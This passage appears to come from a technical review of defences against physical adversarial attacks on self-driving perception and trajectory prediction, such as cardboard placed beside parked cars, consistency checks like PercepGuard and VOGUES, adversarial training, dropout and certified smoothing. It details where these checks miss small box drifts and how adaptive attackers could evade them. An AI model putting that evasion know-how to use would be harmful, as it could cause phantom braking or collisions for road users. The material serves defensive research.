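One cluster of heading errors from the cardboard attack lies at about 57 degrees. An error of that size could pass the check if the box were 0.8 metres off in one direction and then 0.8 metres off in the other. A near-reversal of heading would need a false movement of almost 5 metres, so the check should catch it. A higher frame rate does not tighten the limit, because speed multiplied by the frame interval is the distance moved.

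The steering limit is also very loose. These settings let a car turn in a circle with a radius of 1.6 metres, whereas most cars need roughly 5. With a radius of 5 metres, a false shift of 1 metre would permit a heading change of only 11 degrees. Using the tracker's filtered speed would also reduce the permitted change. In the earlier filter example, a 1 metre error produced a speed of 0.4 metres per second, which permits a change of about 7 degrees even with the 1.6 metre radius.

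The check requires two violations, which can delay the alarm. If only the newest heading is false, the history contains one violation, and the second appears a frame later, when the heading returns to normal. By then the planner has already received the false forecast. In practice the cardboard also disturbs the older frames, which is probably why the check flags as many scenes as it does.

A car cannot slide sideways out of a parking space, but the heading check does not test for this. With a turning radius of 5 metres, a car must drive about 3.2 metres to move 1 metre sideways. A box that drifts straight towards the lane while its heading stays parallel to the kerb violates the bicycle model but passes the check. Comparing the direction of travel with the heading could reveal the drift if it is larger than the normal noise in the boxes.

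That comparison would be weaker for a moving target vehicle. A false sideways speed of 0.7 metres per second, as in one of the camouflage examples, changes the direction of a vehicle driving at 5 metres per second by only 8 degrees, which looks like an ordinary lane change. Even a parked car could pass the check if its heading were wrong by the same amount in every frame. It would then seem to drive in the direction it faces, with no sudden turn to detect.

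Replacing the flagged states has a similar weakness. It works well if only the newest state is false, because the bicycle model then starts from a car at rest. But if the earlier states already contain a false speed, the model continues the false movement.

### Moving like a car

*That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its assigned class. It is designed to detect misclassification, for example when an attacker displays a pattern on the back of a car so that the car behind mistakes it for a person and brakes. In a camera image, the bounding box around a person is usually tall and narrow, and it tends to move towards the edge of the image as the vehicle carrying the camera approaches. The box around a car ahead is wider and often stays near the centre.

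An LSTM learns these patterns from the position, height and width of each box over time:

```
class from image = detector(frame)
class from track = LSTM(box 1, box 2, …, box N)
alarm              if the two classes differ
```

The LSTM needs about five frames. Man and colleagues equate this with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but all their training videos run at five frames per second, where five frames cover nearly a second. The 0.17-second figure would need a separate test at 30 frames per second.

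PercepGuard detected nearly all attacks that weren't designed to evade it, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on real driving videos and 8% in simulation. In road tests with a monitor or projector, it detected 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at about 2 miles per hour, a speed at which a car can plausibly move like a pedestrian.

PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes under the cardboard attack. This 1% is well below its false-alarm rate, so even those four alarms may be unrelated to the attack. Lou and colleagues explain that their attack shifts boxes slightly instead of hiding, creating or misclassifying an object. The parked car is still labelled a car, and its false movement looks like a car pulling out, so the class PercepGuard infers from the movement matches the label.

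PercepGuard's resistance to small changes makes this worse. When Man and colleagues altered box sequences directly, the LSTM kept its original class for at least 87% of them until the new and old boxes overlapped by half or less. This helps against an attacker who wants a car to pass as a person, but it also means that half a metre of drift will rarely affect the result.

Other groups have tested PercepGuard with mixed results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), a paper on defences against adversarial patches, reports an F1 score of 0.78 for PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were misclassified as pedestrians. F1 combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. The rates that Man and colleagues report would give an F1 of about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. The researchers behind the 2023 paper warn that the test sequences were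 hard to create. In *FlyTrap* (2025), which concerns drones that follow a target by camera, PercepGuard flagged an average of 2.8% of one version of the attack, again less than its false-alarm rate.

### Matching a box to the object's parts

An attack that hijacks a track moves the box away from the object, but the object's wheels and bumpers stay where they are. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man et al., 2024) uses this mismatch to detect hijacked and suppressed tracks. It uses pose estimation to find key points on each object, such as a person's joints or a car's wheels, and draws a box around them. It then tries to pair each tracked box with exactly one of these pose boxes. A pair is valid only if the two boxes overlap by at least 50%, by the same measure that fusion software can use to pair camera and LiDAR boxes. If a box of either kind is left unpaired, the system raises an alarm.

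The comparison can expose a movement that is false but normal for a car. Man and colleagues had suggested that PercepGuard might also detect hijacked tracks, but PercepGuard detected none when Muller and colleagues moved cars' boxes 200 pixels to the side to imitate a lane change. VOGUES detected all the digital attacks on vehicles and 99.5% of those on pedestrians. In real videos, it detected 91% of the hijackings of vehicles (33 videos) and all of those of pedestrians (16 videos). The hijackings it missed involved distant vehicles in the dark.

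The overlap test misses smaller shifts, as it does with camera and LiDAR boxes. Seen from behind, a car 1.8 metres wide could appear 0.6 metres out of place without raising an alarm, so a drift of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres over three frames would pass in every frame. This drift is half the size of the one in the earlier filter example and would produce half the forecast error, about 1.3 metres, which is still just enough to put the parked car in the victim vehicle's path. Muller and colleagues did not test such a small drift.

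A stricter threshold would catch more of these attacks but also reject more normal boxes, because key points rarely mark an object's exact edges. Comparing how the parts and the box move between frames might work better. If the wheels stay in place while the box moves 0.2 metres per frame, the trend is suspicious even though each offset is small.

VOGUES also examines camera tracks. It would not detect cardboard that corrupts only the LiDAR bounding box unless the software compared that box with the object parts detected in the camera image, which would be a check between sensors.

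### Checking the points behind a box

A real car's surfaces persist from one LiDAR scan to the next, whereas an attacker who injects false laser returns has to recreate the surfaces in each scan. ADoPT, which Cho and colleagues proposed in 2023, detects this kind of spoofing by checking whether points are consistent over time. Lou and colleagues cite ADoPT and VOGUES among possible defences but tested only PercepGuard.

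ADoPT was built to detect spoofed points, but the points from cardboard are genuine. The cardboard and the parked car both stay in place, so their points should persist like those of any other roadside object. A check for persistence alone would probably not flag them.

The software could detect the attack by comparing the same points with the box. After correcting for the victim vehicle's own movement, it could align two scans of the parked car and measure whether the surfaces had moved. If the box has moved 0.4 metres towards the lane but the rear bumper has not, the box is wrong. This check would not need a second sensor.

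This is difficult because the victim vehicle sees different surfaces of the parked car as it approaches. At first, most points may come from the car's rear, and later many come from its side. For a car 4.5 metres long, the average position of the points could move forward by up to about 2 metres even though the car is parked. To correct for this, the software would have to match the same surface in both scans, which is hard when a distant car returns only a few points. This version of the check still needs to be tested against the cardboard attack.

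### Votes, rules and newer checks

VisionGuard examines images instead of movement. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* extends it to video by taking a majority vote over its decisions on individual frames, and tests this version on clean and attacked traffic signs. If errors in different frames are independent, a detector that is right 80% of the time on single frames would be right 94% of the time after a vote over five. But a printed pattern stays on an object, so the detector may well make the same mistake in every frame.

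Voting is also poorly suited to an attack that needs only one false state, because if the other four frames look normal, they outvote the frame that most affects the prediction. VisionGuard might be more useful against the camouflage pattern, which is visible throughout, but this is untested.

An engineer can also write a rule by hand. *PerceMon* (2021), which monitors perception while a car drives, includes a rule that an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by more than 30%. If overlap means shared area divided by total area, a car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind at a constant distance, could jump 0.97 metres sideways between frames and still pass. The rule is easy to understand and catches large tracking errors, but attacks on the forecast usually cause smaller box errors.

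Among the newer methods, *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on successive images from cameras with overlapping views to detect disturbances over time and between the views. However, it is designed for end-to-end driving, where there is no explicit track to check. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects and also aims to correct their labels. This correction does not apply to the parked-car attack, where the label is already correct.

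In the subtitle of *Spatiotemporal Consistency*, Muller, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the approach a "universal defense" against attacks on autonomous systems. The results so far do not support that claim for attacks on forecasts. Each consistency check covers only the relationship it measures.

### Smooth and adaptive attacks

OMP-Attack spreads the false movement over several states. The paper suggests that filters would miss the attack, but does not test this. The heading check might even work better against OMP-Attack than against the original attack, because the search finds each false state separately and does not appear to require that a car could drive from one to the next. Five false states also give the check more chances to find two violations. Steady drifts with a nearly constant heading, which the camouflage attack aims for, seem more likely to pass the check.

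An adaptive attacker could design the false movement to stay within the heading limit. Lou and colleagues already sort the box errors by heading before searching, so their method could favour errors that keep the heading nearly constant. The CR of 25% with the check in place comes from an attack that ignored the check. An adaptive attacker could still use that attack, so the CR against an adaptive attacker is at least 25%, and it could be as high as the original 40% if staying within the heading limit doesn't weaken the attack.

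Man and colleagues did test adaptive attacks on PercepGuard. The attacker tried to make a car look like a person and also reshape its boxes to suit a person's track. The defence improved greatly when the LSTM also received the victim vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed:

| What the attacker can alter | Boxes only | Boxes and speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch on the car | 86% detected | 99% detected |
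| Almost everything in view except the sky | 42% detected | 97% detected |
| Large patch and the speed sensor | – | 85% detected |
| Large patch, speed sensor and LiDAR | – | 73% detected |

The two columns use different datasets, one of real videos and one from simulation, so the comparison is not exact. It still suggests that a check becomes much harder to evade when it includes a measurement that the attacker cannot easily change, such as the victim vehicle's speed. But accurate speeds would do little for PercepGuard here, because a parked car's pull-out would still look like a car's movement.

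The evidence on VOGUES is harder to interpret. In this defence, Muller and colleagues added an LSTM that checks whether an object's parts move naturally over time, because an attacker who shifts the parts tends to produce impossible poses. According to the abstract, evading VOGUES takes changes to the image 30 times as strong as in earlier attacks, but in the results the changes are 49.9% stronger than in an attack that ignores the defence.

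In 40 simulated videos, where the attacker could change only surfaces a projector could reach, VOGUES detected only 10% of the adaptive attacks, and another 5% failed for other reasons. In the real world, it detected every successful adaptive attack, but the projector used there, which cost about $200, was too weak to display the required pattern. Muller and colleagues estimate that a strong enough projector would cost about $13,000 for use at night and $375,000 for use in daylight. VOGUES's protection against an informed attacker therefore seems to depend heavily on projector brightness. An attack that uses printed paint or cardboard would not face that limit.

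### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that looks low in an experiment can be far too high on the road. Consider a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day and check 200 objects an hour. Together they check two million objects a day:

| False alarms per object | Per car, per hour | Whole fleet, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1.78% | 3.6 | 35,600 |
| 0.05% | 0.1 | 1,000 |

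PercepGuard's false alarm rate is 5% on real videos. VOGUES's is 1.78% for driving, but this is measured per video sample, not per object. VOGUES's overall rate of 3.29% is inconsistent with its separate rates of 1.78% for driving and 2.98% for surveillance, which have a weighted average of about 2.3%. Even allowing one false alarm per car per day would require a rate a hundred times lower than PercepGuard's.

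Real attacks are presumably very rare. If one object in a million were under attack, the fleet would encounter two such objects a day. Even if a detector caught every attack, a 5% false alarm rate would mean that about one alarm in 50,000 was genuine. An operator could not investigate every alarm, and a car that braked for each one would be more dangerous than the attacks.

Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms, but by less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because the conditions that cause them can easily last several frames. Muller and colleagues traced 8% of VOGUES's false alarms to errors in detection or tracking, for example when motion blur hid an object. The rest came from errors in finding the parts of objects, often in uneven light.

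False alarms can also become more common when a detector is used in conditions unlike those it was trained on. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard in simulation and tested it on real videos, its false alarm rate rose to 17%. They advise against training it on American data and using it in Britain without further adjustment.

Cardboard stays beside the parked car, so several passing vehicles may raise an alarm at the same spot, and a fleet operator can compare those alarms. If false alarms occurred independently in 5% of passes, three cars in a row would flag the same harmless object only about once in 8,000 times. An oddly shaped trailer might still trigger an alarm in every car, so a person would have to inspect the recordings. Comparing alarms would not protect the first car, but it could help the operator find an attack that would look like noise in one car's data.

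### After an alarm

Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planner instead of making it ignore the object. This is sensible because real objects sometimes move unusually. Muller and colleagues note that PercepGuard can flag a driver who starts to change lanes and then swerves back. If the software discarded that driver's track, it would lose track of a real car just when the car's movement was especially hard to predict.

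The automatic replacement in the heading check carries a similar risk. Suppose a parked car really pulls out, but the detector gets its heading badly wrong in two frames. The bicycle model might replace the car's latest states with those of a car at rest, and the predictor would then forecast that the car will stay parked. It would be safer to keep both the original and the repaired states. The predictor could make a forecast from each, and the planner could choose a speed that leaves room for either.

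How well this works depends on speed and distance. A victim vehicle 15 metres behind the parked car at 5 metres per second can slow gently at 1 metre per second squared for a second, which gives it two more annotated frames at the nuScenes rate. It then has 10.5 metres left and needs less than 3 to stop with firm braking. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would cover almost 15 metres in that second. Even an immediate emergency stop would take about 12 metres, so the victim would have to start slowing much earlier or move over within its lane.

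Muller and colleagues suggest more cautious driving after a single alert and handing control to a human driver after several in a row. A driverless car has no driver to take over. It could ask a remote operator for help or stop somewhere safe, but both take time, and stopping in traffic is itself dangerous.

An attacker could also trigger the alarm on purpose. Objects that make a parked car's estimated heading flip back and forth may be easier to find than objects that produce a convincing path into the lane. If every alarm made the car brake hard, a consistency check would give the attacker a simpler way to cause hard braking. A gradual response limits that danger, though repeated alarms could still slow traffic.

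## Training, randomising and certifying the models

An alarm doesn't determine what the car should do next. Other defences change the detector or the predictor so that an attack does less harm. A developer can train the predictor on attacked histories, or make one of the models slightly random so that an attacker cannot rely on an exact response. Some kinds of randomness also come with a mathematical guarantee. Lou and colleagues tested one training method and one randomising method against their cardboard attack. The other experiments described here mostly used direct attacks or small artificial changes to a history.

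### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until its forecasts are as close as possible to what the recorded road users did next. Adversarial training first makes each history as misleading as the attack limits allow:

```
choose the weights w that minimise
    the average over training cases of
        max over permitted δ of  loss( predict_w(X + δ), true future )
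```

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation is an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked trajectory histories. Developers have to rerun the attack after every update because the model's weights have changed. Each PGD step needs another pass through the network, so they usually use only a few.

The method works best when a given input always produces the same output, but many predictors forecast several possible futures by drawing random numbers and turning each draw into a different path. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* that this randomness causes two problems.

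One problem is that the gradient changes with each random draw. A step that worsens one forecast may do nothing to the next, so the training attack is weak and the predictor learns to resist only weak attacks. RobustTraj replaces the random draw with its most likely value while computing the attack.

The other problem is that the predictor can learn to ignore the history. Constantly altered histories carry less information, and a model that can generate plausible futures without them may still achieve a tolerable loss. The researchers demonstrated this with a network that had to complete handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. After training on clean images, it drew digits that matched the quarter, but after training with adversarial noise, it drew the same digit for different quarters. A predictor that ignored the history in this way would be hard to attack but useless.

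RobustTraj therefore includes unaltered histories in the training loss and penalises the network if an attack changes its internal summary of the history too much. It also adds artificial but drivable paths to the training data, to protect accuracy when there is no attack.

### Results against direct attacks

In their 2022 paper on the direct attack, Zhang and colleagues avoided adversarial training because it takes a lot of computation and because a model trained against one attack goal might not resist another. They had noticed that attack paths change acceleration unusually often, and they tried two simpler remedies. Augmentation adds random rather than worst-case deviations to the training histories. Smoothing runs an averaging filter along each history during both training and use.

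Together, these remedies reduced the error under attack by 26% (28% according to the paper's introduction) and increased the normal error by 11%. The attacker in this test knew the defence and could compute gradients through the filter, which makes the result more credible. In the case study of the faked lane change, the defence reduced the braking from 12 to 6 metres per second squared, but the forecast still crossed the victim vehicle's path.

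Smoothing without retraining did worse, reducing the error under attack by 13% but raising the normal error by 28%. Smoothing only the histories that a detector flagged reduced the error under attack by almost as much and raised the normal error by only 6%, but the detector also flagged 27% of normal histories.

Cao and colleagues later compared these remedies with RobustTraj on nuScenes. The table shows AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) for the best of five forecasts. The no-attack figures are for the versions prepared for the 0.5 metre attack.

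| Training | No attack | Shifts up to 0.5 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 m | 5.09 m | 8.57 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 2.17 m | 4.14 m | 6.62 m |
| Plain adversarial training | 2.52 m | 3.81 m | 6.81 m |
| RobustTraj | 1.91 m | 2.73 m | 2.86 m |

RobustTraj cut the error under the weaker attack by 46% and raised the error without an attack by only about 3%, compared with 35% for plain adversarial training. In simulated attacks, a planner had ten collisions when it used the ordinary model and none when it used RobustTraj.

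RobustTraj's error hardly grows when the attacker can shift positions twice as far, which is a little suspicious. The model may be that robust, or the 20-step attack used for testing may have failed to find the worst histories. A search that needs no gradients, such as the yes-or-no attack described earlier, would be a good way to check.

The choice of training attack also matters. The study that introduced the direct attack with drivable paths also tested plain adversarial training on AgentFormer. Training on drivable paths reduced the ADE under that attack from 3.39 to 2.54 metres. Training on paths from the older search, some of them undrivable, reduced it only to 2.81 metres and made the model worse against the older attack. Both versions also did worse without an attack, as the miss rate rose from 28% to 35% and 38%.

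Drivable paths may be the wrong training data for defending against an indirect attack. RobustTraj lets each position in a car's history shift independently within a limit. This is unrealistic for a car that someone is driving, but it fairly describes how false bounding boxes can distort the history. But RobustTraj's limits are in metres and apply to positions, while cardboard can also almost reverse a parked car's perceived heading.

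### A small gain against the cardboard attack

Lou and colleagues trained Trajectron++ for ten more epochs (passes through the training data) on false states from their own attack. CR fell only from 40% to 35%, and the final displacement error (FDE) in clean scenes rose slightly, from 2.18 to 2.22 metres. If the test used the same 400 cases as their heading check, phantom collisions fell from about 160 to 140, a difference that could be partly chance.

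They do not say whether they searched for new positions for the cardboard after retraining the predictor. If they reused the old ones, an attacker who knew about the retraining could probably regain some of the five points.

Part of the difficulty may be that a false history can look like a real one. Suppose the training data contain a history in which a parked car moves 0.4 metres towards the lane in each frame. In half of the cases, the car is really pulling out and will be 3.6 metres from its starting point three seconds later. In the other half, the movement is false and the car will still be at the kerb. A predictor that must give a single answer and minimises squared error will forecast the average, 1.8 metres. In the earlier example, the car's outline overlaps the victim vehicle's path at 1.2 metres, so the phantom conflict remains. When the car is really pulling out, the forecast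 is only half the true distance.

A predictor with several outputs could forecast both futures and give each a probability of 50%. This would reflect the uncertainty better, but a cautious planner would still have to react to the possible pull-out. More training cannot help the predictor tell the two cases apart unless the input contains something that distinguishes them, such as a reversed heading. Training may therefore help most against the crudest false histories, which the heading check can already detect.

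Lou and colleagues add that a defender has to know the attack to train against it. A predictor trained only on trajectory histories disturbed by cardboard may not resist the steady drift that the camouflage pattern produces.

### Randomness in the detector

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a neural network at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. Normally, all the units work once training is over. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some of them off in use and runs the network several times on the same input:

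```
box = combine( detect₁(D), detect₂(D), …, detect₅(D) )
```

Lou and colleagues ran the perception model five times, leaving out different units each time, and reduced CR from 40% to 18%. This was a larger reduction than the heading check achieved, and much larger than adversarial training achieved. On 400 cases, the difference would be far too large to be chance.

The cardboard attack is vulnerable to randomising the network because the attacker chooses the cardboard positions to match the box errors of one fixed network. If the network varies between runs, the same cardboard produces a different box error each time.

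In an invented case, the cardboard shifts the parked car's box by 0.9 metres when all units are active. With dropout, five runs give shifts of 0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 metres, which average 0.42. In the earlier filter example, an error in a single box moved the three-second forecast by 1.7 times as much. Averaging would therefore reduce the forecast error from 1.5 metres, which puts the parked car in the victim vehicle's path, to 0.7 metres, which does not. The detector would still produce a reasonable box for the real car in every run, because hundreds of LiDAR points support its true position and only a few support the false one.

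An attacker who knows about the dropout can plan for it. Lou and colleagues already average their attack over different speeds, and an attacker could average over random versions of the detector in the same way, running each candidate placement several times and keeping those that shift the box in most runs. A budget of 100 runs would then cover only 20 placements at five runs each, and fewer placements may work that reliably. As with the heading check, the measured CR of 18% is only a minimum for such an attacker, and an adaptive test would be needed to measure how much higher it could be.

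Lou and colleagues say that dropout significantly increases the computing load and affects real-time performance, but they give no running times. A LiDAR that completes ten scans per second leaves 100 milliseconds to process each one. A detector that needs 30 milliseconds per run would take 150 for five runs in sequence, so it would fall behind the scans. Running them in parallel avoids most of the delay but requires more hardware. If the dropout affects only the last layers of the network, the runs can share the earlier computation, which is usually the larger part.

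They also give no figures for clean scenes. Switching off units can make ordinary boxes less accurate, and a box that jitters from frame to frame creates small false movements. Anyone adopting this defence should first measure how often it makes an unattacked parked car seem to move.

### Noise in the history

Randomised smoothing adds the randomness later, to the predictor's input. The software makes many copies of the state history, adds different random noise to each, makes a forecast from every copy and combines the forecasts:

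```
for i = 1 … N:    Y(i) = predict( X + noise(i) )      noise with standard deviation σ
smoothed forecast = average of Y(1), …, Y(N)
```

It needs no retraining. It differs from the smoothing that Zhang and colleagues used in 2022, which averages neighbouring positions within one history.

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 20 noisy copies in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. The attacks were direct and kept the attacker's original manoeuvre possible. In L-GAP, a dataset from a driving simulator, the attacker turns left across the path of an oncoming car. In rounD, recorded at German roundabouts, the attacker enters in front of a car that is already on the roundabout.

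The researchers compared two kinds of noise. Position noise moves each recorded point independently. Control noise alters quantities such as acceleration and recomputes the path, so the noisy history looks more like something a car could drive. Trajectron++ generally did better with position noise and ADAPT, the other predictor, with control noise. The table uses those settings, with noise of about 0.25 metres and attacks of up to 1 metre:

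| Predictor and dataset | ADE, no attack: plain → smoothed | ADE, attack: plain → smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 → 0.47 m | 2.06 → 2.02 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 → 0.34 m | 6.34 → 2.71 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 → 1.16 m | 2.95 → 1.43 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 → 0.49 m | 0.75 → 0.57 m |

Smoothing reduced the error under attack in all four cases, though the gain was negligible for Trajectron++ on L-GAP. Without an attack, it nearly tripled the error of Trajectron++ on rounD, contradicting the abstract's claim that smoothing does not reduce accuracy in that setting. Adding control noise during training as well gave Trajectron++ a better result on rounD, with an ADE of 1.10 metres under attack and 0.38 without, but it made ADAPT less accurate.

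Poorly chosen noise can also make predictions worse. On rounD, strong control noise raised the error of Trajectron++ under the weakest attack from 5.0 to 10.6 metres. A developer would have to find a suitable noise setting for each predictor and check it again after every update.

Schumann and colleagues don't say whether they computed the attacks against the smoothed predictor or the plain one, but one result suggests the plain one. With ADAPT on L-GAP, the smoothed predictor's error was 1.51 metres under the weakest attack and 1.43 under the strongest, although an attacker with more freedom should do at least as much damage. If the researchers did attack the plain predictor, the figures overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the smoothing.

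### Why noise may not remove a false movement

Randomised smoothing seems less promising against an indirect attack, because the noisy copies are all made from the false history. Averaging their forecasts largely cancels the added noise but leaves the false movement in place. For a predictor that extrapolates in a straight line, the noise cancels completely, and the drift in the earlier filter example would on average still produce a forecast error of 2.6 metres.

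Smoothing helps when a predictor is so sensitive that one pattern of tiny deviations causes a huge error but a slightly different pattern does not. Many direct attacks rely on such patterns, which could explain why smoothing helped Trajectron++ so much on rounD, where the attack had raised its error from 0.12 to 6.34 metres. Smoothing probably helps less when a parked car seems to drift steadily into the lane, because it is reasonable to predict from that history that the car will keep moving.

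Dropout in the detector acts before the false history exists and can stop the false box from forming. This may be why it worked well against the cardboard, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same attack.

Averaging causes another problem when the forecasts describe different manoeuvres. If ten copies produce a forecast that a car will stay parked and ten produce a forecast that it will move out by 3 metres, the average forecast is that the car will stop halfway into the lane. It would be better to give the planner both groups of forecasts than their average.

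### Guaranteed limits on the forecast

An experiment shows how a defence performs against the attacks tested, while a certificate is a proof that changing the history by less than a certain amount can't cause more than a stated effect. The proof holds whether the change comes from a driver, a piece of cardboard or ordinary sensor noise, so a certificate for a direct attack would also hold for an indirect one.

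Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, produce such limits for pedestrians. They make 100 noisy copies of a history, pass each through a filter that removes some of the noise, and take the median forecast for every coordinate and future step. The limits come from the same 100 forecasts. With noise of 0.2 metres, and changes to the history of up to 0.1 metres, they are roughly the 31st and the 69th forecast in order of size:

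```
lower limit = percentile Φ(−0.1 / 0.2) = 31%
upper limit = percentile Φ( 0.1 / 0.2) = 69%
```

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A change of 0.1 metres moves the whole cloud of noisy histories by half a standard deviation, which can shift the median no further than these percentiles. (Strictly, the percentiles from 100 copies are estimates, so the limits are only as reliable as those estimates.)

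Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. For EqMotion, the most accurate of the three predictors tested, the final error rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, but its certified worst-case error was 2.07 metres. At least one neighbouring pedestrian was inside the certified limits in 57% of cases, whereas the forecast collided with a neighbour in about 11%. A planner that kept clear of everything within the limits would therefore react to many conflicts that would not occur.

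The 0.1 metres also applies to all nine positions in the history combined. If each is wrong by the same distance, the guarantee covers errors of up to about 3 centimetres per position.

The method takes less than 0.1 seconds per forecast on a single graphics card, so a car whose predictor gives one forecast could compute the limits while driving. When the predictor gives 20 forecasts, the certificate covers only the one closest to what actually happens, and the car can't tell which one that is while driving.

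### From noise level to radius

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, turn the question round. They set a limit on the acceptable forecast error and calculate how much the history can change before the guarantee fails. This distance is the certified radius:

```
radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here σ is the noise level and p is the probability that a noisy copy leads to an acceptable forecast. The method uses a cautious lower estimate of p, computed from many samples. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

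If 90% of the noisy copies lead to acceptable forecasts, then in the worst case all the unacceptable histories lie behind a flat boundary 1.28 standard deviations from the original history. A smaller change to the history cannot move the centre of the noisy copies past that boundary, so at least half of them still lead to acceptable forecasts. The certificate guarantees only that proportion, so some forecasts may still be unacceptable.

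With noise of 0.2 metres and a probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.26 metres. This is again a total over the history, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts:

| Change to the history | Size | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m in each of five positions | 0.22 m | Yes |
| 0.5 m in the newest position | 0.50 m | No |
| 1 m in the newest position | 1.00 m | No |
| Drift of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m | 1.50 m | No |

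The second row shows a 1 metre box error after the tracker in the earlier example has halved it. The errors that cardboard typically causes are therefore too large for this certificate. The certificate does not cover a reversed heading at all, because TrajRS and the method of Bahari and colleagues both take only positions as input. Extending the formula to headings would not help much. With p at 0.9, covering a turn of 172 degrees would require noise of about 134 degrees, which would leave the predictor with almost no information about where the car was pointing.

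### Can more noise enlarge the radius?

According to the formula, noise of 0.8 metres would give a radius of just over 1 metre if p stayed at 0.9. But p usually falls as the noise grows. Take the simple predictor that extends the line through the last two positions, half a second apart, for three seconds. Its forecast is 7 times the newest position minus 6 times the one before, so noise in the history makes the forecast vary by 9.2 times as much. If a forecast is acceptable when it moves the parked car less than 1.2 metres towards the lane, the results are:

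| Noise | Variation in the forecast | p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.8 m | 0.74 | 0.13 m |
| 0.4 m | 3.7 m | 0.63 | 0.13 m |
| 0.8 m | 7.4 m | 0.56 | 0.13 m |

The radius is the same every time because this predictor can actually fail after a change of 13 centimetres. It fails if the newest position is off by 10 centimetres towards the lane and the one before it by 9 centimetres the other way. A certificate can measure this weakness but not remove it. A learned predictor trained on noisy histories may do better, but it would respond somewhat more slowly to real movement.

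Raising p while keeping the noise at 0.2 metres is no easier. A radius of 1 metre would need a success probability p of 0.9999997, and confirming that probability at the confidence level used in TrajRS would take about 24 million forecasts.

TrajRS used up to 1 metre of noise on one set of pedestrian data, with 10,000 noisy copies per case. If every copy succeeds, the certified radius at 1 metre of noise is about 3.2 metres, so certificates of more than a metre are possible. Smoothing at that noise level lowered the ADE of Trajectron++ for the best of 20 forecasts from 0.29 to 0.26 metres, but raised MemoNet's from 0.21 to 0.59 metres. Part of the improvement for Trajectron++ probably comes from TrajRS grouping similar forecasts and discarding outliers.

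These large radii depend on a generous definition of an acceptable forecast. In the main experiments on this dataset, only the best of 20 forecasts had to have an ADE below 2 metres, so the other 19 could be worse. In the earlier parked-car example, the forecast that edged into the victim vehicle's path had an ADE of just 1.4 metres, so it would count as acceptable. Zhang and colleagues also define a stricter certificate, which aims to cover all of a predictor's possible forecasts. On one pedestrian example with 0.3 metres of noise, it gave Trajectron++ a radius of 0.73 metres but could not certify AgentFormer until they relaxed the error limit to 3 metres.

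A certificate for the parked car would need a different test, such as whether any likely forecast crosses the victim vehicle's plan. This test also wouldn't require the true future. TrajRS compares forecasts with what the pedestrian did next, so it can certify a predictor on recorded data but can't be used in a moving car to check whether the current forecast is safe.

Bahari and colleagues tested their method on one case with real perception errors. They ran an existing detector and tracker on a nuScenes scene, then compared forecasts made from the resulting history with forecasts made from the hand-labelled one. The plain predictor's two forecasts were far apart, while both of the smoothed predictor's forecasts stayed within the certified limits. Repeating this test on many scenes, with and without cardboard beside a parked car, would show how often real box errors are small enough for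 the guarantee to apply.

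## Predictors that use perception uncertainty or sensor features

With adversarial training or randomised smoothing, the predictor still receives one position per object and frame, with no indication of how reliable it is. Many trackers calculate that reliability, but Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that perception usually passes on only the most likely state. Suppose the tracker places the parked car 0.9 metres too close to the lane. The predictor would receive the same position whether the tracker's standard deviation was 0.1 metres, which would indicate that the car had almost certainly moved, or 1 metre, which would mean it could well still be at the kerb.

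The single track also omits other plausible matches between boxes and any evidence the boxes don't contain, such as whether the car's wheels are turning. Some researchers therefore pass perception uncertainty to the predictor. Others train perception and prediction as one network, so that the predictor can use much more than the boxes.

Adding the uncertainty to the input is not enough by itself. Predictors of this kind learn by maximising the probability they assign to what really happened, and for any one training case that probability is highest when the forecast is an extremely narrow spike on the true position. Ivanovic and colleagues found that a predictor trained this way stayed overconfident even when it received the tracker's uncertainty. They added a second term that penalises a forecast whose spread differs from the tracker's:

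```
maximise   log probability of the true future
           − distance( forecast distribution, true position with the tracker's spread )
```

### Keeping more than one match

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022) removed the explicit track in *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding*. For each box, their network scores the boxes in the previous frame as possible predecessors, keeps up to ten, and combines their motion histories, weighted by score. A wrong match then contributes a little to the history instead of replacing it. The network also receives a description of how well each pair of boxes fits together, so it can rely less on the newest box when that box fits badly. This could help against cardboard attacks, which exploit the newest state.

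They tested the method on vehicles in nuScenes, with two seconds of history and three-second forecasts:

| Version | Final displacement error |
|---|---|
| Trained on hand-labelled histories | 148.8 |
| Trained on tracked histories | 118.5 |
| Learned matching, best match only | 115.0 |
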